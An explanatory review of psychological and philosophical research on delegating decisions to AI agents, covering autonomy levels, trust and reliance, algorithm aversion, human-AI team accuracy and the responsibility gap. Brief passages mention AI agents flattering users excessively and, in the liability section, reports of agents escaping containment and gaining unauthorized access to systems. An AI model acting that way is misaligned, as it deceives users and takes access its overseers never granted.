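# Delegating decisions to autonomous AI: psychological findings on trust, responsibility and human oversight

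## What delegating a decision to an AI means and how it is studied

Delegating a decision means giving another party the authority to make it or carry it out. People have long delegated to employees, brokers and committees. They now also delegate to AI agents, which are systems that act towards a goal on a person's behalf with little step-by-step instruction. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human-computer interaction study when people delegate, how responsible they feel afterwards, and how others judge the person who delegated (the principal) when something goes wrong.

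A hiring manager with four hundred applications for one post lets an AI agent read them, reject most of the applicants and invite twenty to interview. The agent misreads a gap in one applicant's employment record and rejects her, although she is better qualified than half of the twenty. Why did this manager delegate the work, when a colleague with the same software might have insisted on reading the files? Who is responsible for the rejection: the manager, the company, the firm that built the agent, or nobody? And would anyone notice the mistake? Quite possibly nobody would, because the applicant got a polite email and the manager got twenty decent candidates.

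### Advice, approval and full delegation

In the case above, the agent sent the rejections itself, which is delegation without approval. It would have been delegation with approval if the agent had prepared the rejections and held them until the manager signed them off, and advice if it had only scored each applicant and left the decision to the manager.

Engineers have drawn up scales of this kind for decades, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort AI agents by the role the user keeps. An operator does the work and calls on the agent for help with part of it, such as summarizing one CV. A collaborator divides the files with the agent and can take any of them back. When the user is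 a consultant, the agent runs the whole search but asks along the way what the manager is looking for. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential, such as sending the rejections. An observer can only read the log and press an emergency stop.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice separate from its capability, so even a very capable agent may have to ask before every step. Whoever designed the screening product had therefore already settled part of how much the manager would delegate. Among the open problems for agents that need approval, Feng and colleagues list how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping". A manager in the approver role who signs every batch without reading it has delegated about as much as an observer has, although a human formally made the decision.

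Researchers define "delegation" in different ways. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, use it to mean the transfer of authority to carry out a task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also counts letting an AI's answer stand without revision, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) counts adopting an AI recommendation in a consequential decision with little independent checking. By those two definitions, a manager who asks an AI for scores and follows them without much thought has delegated, even though the manager kept full formal power to decide. A figure for how many people "delegate" can therefore measure different things in different papers.

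Much of the experimental literature concerns advice, and there are good reasons to doubt that its findings apply to delegation. People who take advice see the recommendation before deciding whether to follow it, whereas people who delegate without reserving the right to approve the decision have to judge the agent, because there is no decision yet to judge. Delegation also has a drawback that advice lacks, which *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) describes as a transfer of power and a loss of control. Finally, bad advice can do harm only if a person accepts it, a check that is missing when the AI acts without approval.

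*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference in an experiment. Its 121 participants, all from the US or the UK, read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three chatbots, which the experimenters had built around each participant's measured values. The first chatbot recommended the option those values favoured and argued from the same values. The second recommended that option for other reasons. The third argued from the participant's values to the opposite conclusion. Participants most often chose to ask the third chatbot for advice (40% of choices, against 31% and 29% for the other two).

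Participants then considered new tasks, such as screening job candidates, and this time they could refuse all three chatbots. They refused in 12% of cases when the chatbot would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. For tasks that affected other people, refusals rose from 13% for advice to 40% for action. The earlier favourite also lost its lead, and no other chatbot clearly replaced it.

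The comparison between advice and action is the sound one, because both questions used the same six tasks, while the drafting question used different situations. The change in which chatbot people preferred is harder to interpret. Participants had read the replies to the dilemmas but had to guess how each chatbot would handle the new tasks, so Park and colleagues do not attribute the change to autonomy alone. The experiment shows that willingness to consult an AI is a poor guide to willingness to let it act. But no real applicant's job was at stake, so it is probably weak evidence of how often a real manager with four hundred files would refuse to delegate.

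### Trust and reliance

Trust alone doesn't explain why the manager handed the work to the agent, for reasons given in two older papers. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. They distinguish this willingness from actually taking the risk. Their example is a supervisor who lets an employee handle an important account and will suffer if the employee mishandles it. In their model, the supervisor compares trust in the employee with the risk in the situation, and delegates only if the trust is greater. A supervisor can therefore delegate a small account to an employee but refuse to delegate a large one, with the same trust in the employee each time.

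That model concerns people, because Mayer and colleagues require the trusted party to be identifiable and to seem to act with a will of its own. They point out that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather without trusting it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, wanted a definition that also covered autopilots and factory control systems. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system, or of switching it on and leaving it to work. *Trust Us* combines the two definitions of trust by having a person weigh the attitude against perceived risk to form an intention.

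Trust and reliance do not always go together. Lee and See note that an operator may trust an automated system and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also cooperate with parties they do not trust when they lack an alternative, as Mayer and colleagues observe. A manager who thinks poorly of the screening agent but needs a shortlist by Friday will use it anyway. A survey that asks people whether they trust AI therefore cannot replace a measure of whether they rely on it.

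Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

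| | The person follows the AI | The person rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Correct reliance: a sound shortlist stands | Under-reliance: the manager overturns a sound shortlist |
| **The AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the qualified applicant stays rejected | Correct rejection: the manager spots the error and invites her |

Algorithm aversion, a preference for human decisions even where the algorithm does better, produces under-reliance. Over-reliance can come from automation bias, where people use a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves, or from automation complacency, where they monitor a usually reliable system too little to notice its failures.

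To use the table, someone has to know the right answer. In hiring, people rarely do, because a rejected applicant never gets to show how well she would have done the job. The table also treats each decision separately, whereas a principal who delegates without approval chooses once for the whole batch. Suppose the agent misjudges 40 of the 400 applicants and the manager, reading alone, would have misjudged 60. Delegating every decision is then the better choice, but it still leaves 40 cases of over-reliance. If the manager knew that the agent was weak on applicants with gaps in employment, the manager could do better still by reading only those files. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also say trust can be more or less specific, attaching to particular functions or to the system as a whole.

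### Felt responsibility, blame and liability

Responsibility for a delegated decision has at least three meanings, and studies that seem to disagree sometimes measure different ones. Felt responsibility is how responsible the principal feels for the decision or its outcome, and researchers measure it by asking the principal. Blame is the moral fault that observers assign to a party after harm, so researchers measure it by asking observers. Liability is the legal duty to answer or pay for the harm, which statutes and courts determine.

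Feeling responsible, being blamed and being legally liable don't always go together. The manager may feel little responsibility for the rejected applicant, having never opened her file. Her friends may blame the manager for not opening it. A court might order the company to pay, whether or not anyone blames its directors or the manager feels responsible.

Felt responsibility matters before any harm occurs because it gives the principal a reason to check. Blame depends heavily on how free the blamed party seemed to be. Mayer and colleagues describe employees who question a manager's integrity over an inconsistent decision, then stop when they learn that the manager was following orders from above. With an AI agent, observers have to judge how free both the machine and the people around it were. Some philosophers fear that this can leave a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly be held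 responsible for a harm. Madeleine Elish has described the opposite danger, the moral crumple zone, where a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

### The kinds of evidence

In a vignette study, participants read about a case, usually a hypothetical one, and judge it. The method suits research on blame because an experimenter can describe the same wrongful rejection twice, once with a human assistant and once with an AI, and attribute any difference in judgement to that change. It cannot establish how people would react to the real event. Mittal and colleagues had 73 experienced users of AI agents read scenarios in which an agent mishandled a delegated task. Users who had experienced a given failure rated it about 0.6 points less severe on a five-point scale than users who only found it plausible, and they thought it easier to notice. This gap is a reason for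 caution about ratings of imagined harm, though part of it may be due to selection, because anyone whom a failure had put off agents altogether was unlikely to be in the sample.

Incentivised experiments give participants' choices real consequences, usually financial ones. Mayer and colleagues cite Kee and Knox, who argued in 1970 that researchers can't study trust properly unless something meaningful is at stake and the person who trusts is aware of the risk. A participant who loses part of a bonus when the AI errs is at least in that position. But the sums are usually small, and the tasks tend to be simple and short, unlike deciding about a stranger's career.

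Researchers need to know where the errors are to measure whether people catch them, so they set a controlled task, plant mistakes in the AI's output and count how many participants spot them. This design fills in the bottom row of the table directly. The results depend on how frequent and obvious the errors are, and participants who know they are being studied may be more alert, or care less, than they would at work.

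Interviews and open-ended reports are good for finding out why people delegate and for discovering problems that no experimenter had thought to test, but they are bad for measuring how common those problems are. Mittal and colleagues drew up a list of 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts, then asked 73 participants to recall a case of their own. Only 36 described a specific failure, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After reading concrete scenarios, at least one participant reported having experienced each kind. The number of participants who had experienced a kind of failure was unrelated to how often participants recalled it unprompted (a rank correlation of −0.06) or how often Reddit users reported it (0.03). For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery by an agent had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

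A worse limitation of self-reports is that people cannot report a failure they never noticed, even when prompted. Across the 23 kinds of failure, participants tended to expect the more severe ones to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61).

Usage logs record what people do on very large numbers of real tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Based on an AI model's classification of the transcripts, people made on average about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The company acknowledges that it cannot see what happened afterwards, such as whether anyone used the code.

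Logs also don't show why people act as they do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may well be right, but confirming it would require knowing how many errors each group missed, which the logs do not record. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement for a feature that replaces most human approvals, illustrates why both logs and experiments are needed. Users approve 97% of permission requests,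 which could be sensible if nearly all are harmless, but when experimenters planted a dangerous command, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it.

### Three views and five questions

People who accept most of this evidence still draw different conclusions from it. Some think people should delegate more, because they often make decisions themselves that a well-tested system would make better. Others think a responsible human should stay in charge of consequential decisions, because somebody has to be able to answer for them. Still others think individual overseers miss too much to serve as a safeguard, so protection has to come from something other than one person's vigilance.

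The views part on five questions that research can address:

- When do people hand a decision to an AI, and when do they keep it?
- Does delegating to an AI make people behave less honestly?
- Whom do others blame when a delegated decision causes harm?
- Do people notice an AI agent's mistakes?
- What makes human oversight more effective?

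## The case for delegating more decisions to AI

People who favour more delegation think that refusing to delegate is usually the worse mistake. If an AI agent screening job applications wrongly rejects a good applicant, critics can blame the agent. But if a manager reads all four hundred applications and wrongly rejects the same applicant, nobody checks whether the agent would have invited her to interview, so the harm from not delegating goes unnoticed. On this view, a manager who makes more errors than the agent owes the applicants a reason for not delegating the screening.

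The case for delegating more decisions to AI depends on machines deciding better than people in many ordinary cases and on people being bad at taking advantage of this. Good evidence supports both claims, though much of it comes from narrower tasks than those an AI agent handles.

### Statistical rules against expert judgement

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried in the 1920s to predict which Illinois prisoners would break their parole. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, and added up the scores. He then compared the totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the two psychiatrists, and 86% for the totals.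 Predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists, and 51% for the totals. Burgess's method therefore did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. It also produced a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and concluded that statistical rules almost never did worse than experts. Later reviews mostly support this. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found formal rules about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour. According to Recht, the rules clearly won 46% of the review's 136 comparisons, roughly tied 48% and clearly lost fewer than 6%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006)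 covered 67 studies from 56 years of research and also found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. Experts did better in only 10% of its 48 most rigorous comparisons. Ties also support delegation, because a rule that only equals an expert usually costs much less to run.

Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from how the comparison is set up. The expert and the rule receive the same data, choose from a short list of outcomes, and are scored on their average performance. If 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them will reoffend, a rule that predicts "will not reoffend" for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who knows the 30% rate and uses intuition to pick which 30 will reoffend is right only 58 times on average, if the intuition carries no information. The best prediction for people with identical data depends only on how often each outcome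 occurs among them, which is what a statistical rule estimates.

Experts can still predict better than a statistical table if they know something relevant that the data don't include. In Meehl's example, a table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on a Friday, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg will put the chance near zero. Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice such facts, but said that one can still count how often they are right when they depart from the table.

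Meehl's comparison of expert judgment with statistical rules now applies to more decisions, because language models can turn interviews and medical notes into data that a rule can use. But researchers could check the record of the rules in these reviews against known outcomes. An AI agent that reads CVs may have no such record for the job in question, and seventy years of success with tested formulas doesn't show that the agent will choose well.

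### Losing faith in a better forecaster

People often prefer a human's judgment to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm has a good record. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments to find out why in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how real MBA students had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details.

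Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the correct answers, another watched the model make them, a third did both, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer earned $1. Participants made one choice for all ten students and couldn't overrule the model afterwards, so those who chose the model delegated the forecasts without approving each one.

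In all four experiments where Dietvorst and colleagues varied what participants saw, those who had seen a model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model than those who had not. In two of these experiments, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the human and the model forecasts saw the model do better. Even these participants were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference could have been chance in one of the four comparisons.

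Confidence ratings partly explain this. In the first experiment, participants without any practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, higher than their confidence in themselves (2.70). Those who had watched only the model rated it at 2.49, while those who had seen only their own mistakes lost little confidence in themselves. Participants were therefore quicker to give up on a model that erred than on a person who erred, although they had no general dislike of algorithms at the outset. Pride in their own work can't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger.

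But the MBA model wasn't very good. It would have earned the average participant $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts, so it missed the five-percentile target more than four times in five. Anyone who saw those errors might hesitate to use it. The airline task is more convincing evidence because its model was far better than the participants. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a large enough advantage would persuade people to use a model, and an AI that makes very few visible mistakes may have that advantage.

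People can also be slow to learn how good an AI is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment in which 240 participants used a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. They revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but at only about half the rate implied by probability theory. They also carried their opinion of it from one task to the next, although its accuracy differed between tasks. Somebody who tried a weak AI two years ago may therefore underuse a strong one now. The same habits would lead people to overuse an AI with an undeserved good reputation, so this finding supports better-informed delegation more than delegation in general.

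Many more people choose to use an algorithm when they can adjust its output. In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), 288 participants forecast students' results on a maths test, knowing that the model they could use was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and 73% did when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

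Participants who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average. They made more accurate forecasts than the group with the all-or-nothing choice, mainly because more of them used the model. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment didn't affect how many people accepted the model, so a very small adjustment may be enough.

Employers could encourage delegation by letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts, but Dietvorst and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people's adjustments made the forecasts worse. The right to adjust may therefore be useful mainly for persuading people to delegate. Adjusting also takes time. The participants looked at all 20 forecasts, whereas a manager delegates 400 applications to avoid looking at each one.

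### Handing over the wrong cases

Besides being willing to delegate, a person who delegates only some cases has to pick the right ones. Suppose a person gets 38 of 40 easy cases right but only 32 of 60 hard ones, while an AI gets 80% of each kind right.

| Who decides | Easy cases correct (of 40) | Hard cases correct (of 60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides everything | 38 | 32 | 70 |
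| The AI decides everything | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| The person delegates only the hard cases | 38 | 48 | 86 |
| The person delegates only the easy cases | 32 | 32 | 64 |

Someone who knows which cases are hard can outscore the AI by six points. But delegating the routine work and keeping the difficult cases, which may feel responsible, leads to a lower score than delegating nothing.

Partial delegation also beats full delegation only when people hand over most of the hard cases. Each hard case a person delegates adds about 0.27 correct answers on average, and each easy one subtracts 0.15. Even someone who never delegates an easy case by mistake must hand over at least 38 of the 60 hard ones to do better than the AI alone. Anyone who can't recognise that many would do better to delegate everything.

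*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) found that people are bad at choosing when to delegate to AI. In the experiment, detailed in the 2019 working paper *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, online workers chose one of ten categories for each of 100 photographs and earned five cents per correct answer. Working alone, they got 71.7% right on average, while an image-recognition system got 77%. A second group could pass any photograph to the system and still earn the five cents if it was right. This group got 74%, below the system's own score and not reliably better than people who couldn't delegate.

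Among the easier photographs, people delegated more of those that others tended to get wrong. But among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could identify, the delegation rate had no relation to difficulty. People also delegated rarely when left to their own judgement, handing over only 13 photographs in 100 in a second experiment. In the worked example above, 13 delegations would raise the person's score from 70 to only about 73.5, even if all 13 were hard cases.

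Fügener and colleagues then advised some participants to delegate any photograph they were less than fully certain about, and automatically delegated such photographs for others. In both groups, about a third of the photographs went to the system. Most participants who got the advice seem to have followed it willingly, which counts against algorithm aversion as the explanation. Accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and to 77.5% with automatic delegation, and neither result was better than the system alone.

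The researchers blame poor self-knowledge, because participants couldn't tell which of the hard photographs were beyond them. This is partly right, but participants did have some sense of their limits. When those in the group without advice kept a photograph instead of delegating it, they were right 87% of the time if they felt fully certain and 43% if they felt least certain. They misjudged photographs that were hard but looked easy. In a further experiment, feedback after every answer didn't increase delegation, although those participants were much less accurate overall and may not have been trying very hard.

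The best results came when the system decided which cases to delegate. The researchers tested this by combining its answers with those already given by 146 people, using each person's answers only for photographs on which the system's confidence score was below 71.7%, people's average accuracy. Accuracy rose to 87%, and only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the system alone. This supports letting AI allocate work as well as do it, and also shows that people who are less accurate than an AI overall can still improve its results. The approach depends on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy, as it did here, where the scores predicted 76.9% accuracy and the system achieved 77%. If an agent misjudged an unusual CV with high confidence, it would not refer the CV to the manager.

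### When people keep the final say

Many organizations let an AI recommend and a person decide, hoping to combine the strengths of both. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

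The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI, which fits the bird results.

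People made the final decision in more than 95% of these human-AI systems, so the review comes close to measuring how a human veto affects accuracy. This is probably the most useful published result for advocates of delegation, because it suggests that the veto lowers accuracy specifically in tasks where the AI is better. But the review compares each combination with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, which the researchers identified afterwards. A company has to find out beforehand whether its managers or its software choose better applicants, and few companies have tested this.

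The same team has since repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Fewer than a tenth of the results address the second comparison, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to −0.20. The agents may also have made mistakes that the team's small checks missed. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments show the same pattern, and the shortfall has persisted with better AI.

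Neither review shows that people should leave every task to the better performer. Results varied greatly between experiments. The first review found losses mainly in tasks where people chose from fixed options, and a small, uncertain gain in tasks where they created something. In the newer review, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, since those studies may have differed in other ways. The hypothesis agrees with the worked example, where dividing the cases well produced the best score.

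### What accuracy leaves out

Advocates of delegation can accept that people want more than accuracy from a decision. For one thing, some errors matter more than others. Suppose the person in the example makes 30 errors that cost $100 each, and the AI makes 20, of which 18 cost $100 and two cost $1,000. The AI is more accurate, but its errors cost $3,800 in total, compared with $3,000 for the person's. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail, where it may be worth keeping a person who can catch rare but disastrous errors, even if the AI is better on average. An advocate can reply that the comparison should include how much harm each error does, and that someone still has to show that the person catches the disastrous ones.

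Other objections to delegation would remain even if we could measure all its downsides perfectly. Many people dislike machines making moral decisions, however well they perform, and some philosophers worry about a responsibility gap. Some decisions also differ from the prediction tasks on which statistical rules outperform experts. Meehl himself thought expert judgement was indispensable for open-ended questions, and Recht warns that scoring people on averages can leave little room for discretion in individual cases. A rejected applicant may reasonably want someone to consider her own circumstances, even if never doing so would produce better shortlists.

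Recht also warns that reliance on algorithms erodes expertise. This should worry advocates of delegation in particular, because the best results with the photographs came from a system that passed its hardest cases to people. Those people could recognise a dog or a kettle without practice, but a manager who has not read an application in five years may be much less help when an agent passes on a hard one.

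## The case for keeping a responsible human in charge

Even if the screening agent makes fewer mistakes than the manager, an applicant it wrongly rejects may want to know why she didn't get an interview and to have somebody look at her file again. People who think a responsible human should stay in charge believe she is entitled to both, however accurate the agent is on average. For a consequential decision, they want a person who understands it well enough to explain it, has the power to change it, and will answer for it if it is wrong.

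Supporters of keeping a responsible human in charge can accept all the evidence that statistical rules outperform experts and still think a low error rate is an inadequate response to someone harmed by an error. They also expect accountability to prevent some errors, because a manager who will have to explain a rejection has a reason to check it before sending it. They can leave trivial decisions to machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, want to protect human control wherever basic rights such as life, physical integrity, freedom and privacy are at stake.

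### The responsibility-gap argument

The best-known argument for this view is that learning machines can cause harms for which nobody could fairly answer, even if everyone were willing to. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have known the relevant facts.
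2. The people who build and use a learning machine lack that control and knowledge for some of what it does.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So for some harms, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thinks that with ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. It describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who knows this and switches the machine on takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

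Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office tower whose elevators adapt to traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering couldn't have ruled it out either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The manufacturer may know that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, but Matthias doesn't think this figure helps to decide who is responsible for the other cases.

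Many current AI agents are a less extreme case than the elevator because their models stay fixed between updates, so a company can test them before use. But Matthias also points out that people can't read what a neural network has learned the way they can read a list of rules. They can only test it on examples, which may not include an applicant like the one in the hiring case.

Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert check every output. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the program. In other cases, the machine works too fast for a person to follow or has information that the person lacks.

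Sparrow asks who would be guilty if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, or the aircraft may have learned to act in ways they couldn't predict. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but didn't choose the target. Sparrow argues that the aircraft itself could be responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to involve suffering. We could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would not be punishment unless we could also feel sorry for it.

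Matthias thinks modern societies can't do without learning machines, so morality and law will have to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons at all, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death. He argues that killing people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. An employer owes a rejected applicant less than an army owes the people it kills, so Sparrow's reasoning doesn't show that companies should avoid using AI agents to screen applicants. But rejected applicants do seem to have a weaker form of the relatives' claim to an explanation.

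### Does responsibility stay with whoever deploys the system?

One reply is that somebody chose to use the machine and accepted the risk. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for the people it kills, even though nobody can predict exactly where each shell will land. By the same reasoning, an officer who launches an autonomous aircraft, or a manager who switches on a screening agent, would be responsible for what it does.

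Some recent authors defend versions of this reply. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a fully automated car factory in which a person only presses the start button. When a part is missing, the robots improvise a replacement and build a car that differs from the design. Calderonio argues that the robots made no decision, because they were only executing a program that somebody else had started. But Calderonio grants that it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible for a result they could neither foresee nor control, which supports most of Matthias's argument.

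In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) responds to reports of AI agents escaping containment and gaining unauthorized access to systems. Burgess assigns "ultimate responsibility" for an agent to its owner, and final responsibility for using it to the end user, on the grounds that whoever receives a service is free to refuse it. That reason seems insufficient, because a manager who was free to refuse the screening agent may still have been unable to know what it would do. Burgess also accepts that an agent's decision may have no traceable causal connection to any particular human.

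Sparrow replies that the comparison with artillery fails once a machine really chooses its targets, because an officer who answers for an autonomous aircraft is answering for the aircraft's decision, and a stray shell involves no such decision. Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders don't control them but not enough to be responsible themselves.

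Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers arguably supports holding the officer responsible. If an officer sent armed children into battle and they shot civilians, most people would blame the officer for giving weapons to people who weren't fit to decide how to use them. The officer could hardly use the lack of control as an excuse, because giving up control was the offence. Sparrow also accepts that, for now, officers are responsible for what autonomous weapons do, just as they are with artillery.

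The reply therefore works well when the person who deploys a system knows what kind of mistake it makes. Someone who drives with worn brakes is responsible for the crash even without knowing when or where it will happen. Similarly, a manager who has read that the agent misjudges people with employment gaps, and uses it on them anyway, is responsible for rejecting this applicant. Matthias asks for too much foresight if he means that the manager had to predict this particular error to be responsible for it.

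Holding the manager responsible for the agent's mistakes is harder to justify when nobody could have discovered the agent's weakness, or when deploying the agent was the right choice despite it. If the agent wrongly rejects 40 applicants and the manager would have wrongly rejected 60, the manager seems to have done nothing wrong by delegating. Nobody is then at fault for the 40 rejections, though the manager might not have been at fault for the 60 either, since a careful manager can make honest mistakes. But a manager who read the file can explain what seemed wrong with it and can read it again. Delegation in this case deprives the applicant of an explanation and a way to get the decision changed, and she may care about those more than about having someone to blame.

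Another possible reply is that some harms are nobody's fault and society should share their cost. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society pays, as it does for many accidents through taxes and insurance. Lawmakers could likewise make companies compensate the victims of an agent's errors, regardless of fault. Calderonio objects that such legal solutions are often conventions that avoid the moral problem. Still, compulsory compensation would give companies a reason to buy better agents, and many victims would rather be compensated than have someone to blame. The greater difficulty is that someone must discover an error before its victims can be compensated, and an applicant who receives a polite rejection email can't tell whether the agent made one.

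Philosophers haven't settled the matter. Calderonio's survey of the debate includes authors who think the gap is real, others who think it is real but solvable, and a few, such as Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs, who deny that it exists. There is also a danger in closing it too eagerly. If we insist on naming a responsible person whatever control they had, we create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Sparrow concludes that autonomous weapons are unfair either to their victims or to the officer who has to answer for them. (Whom people in fact blame is a separate question, which experiments can address.)

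### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent the gap from arising. Many governments and campaigners in the debate on autonomous weapons had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build one from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a phobia fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these tests into two conditions for machines, which they call tracking and tracing.

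Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. A system can fail at this even while it gives the right answers, and it may stop giving them when circumstances change. For example, one image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but someone noticed that it was detecting snow. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so the classifier would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

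Suppose the screening agent treats every gap in employment as a sign of unreliability. The manager would distinguish between an applicant who took two years off to care for a parent and one who lost a job for stealing, but the agent gives both the same low score. Its decisions don't vary with the manager's reasons, so it fails the tracking condition for these applicants, even if its shortlist is good overall. The manager could fix this without improving the agent, by sending every file with a gap to a human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a similar fix for a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists, which might stay under control if it has its own lane.

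The reasons that matter can be those of designers or legislators as well as the manager's, such as the reasons behind laws against discrimination. Control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An employer who deliberately used the agent to exclude mothers could have full control of it, and would therefore be to blame.

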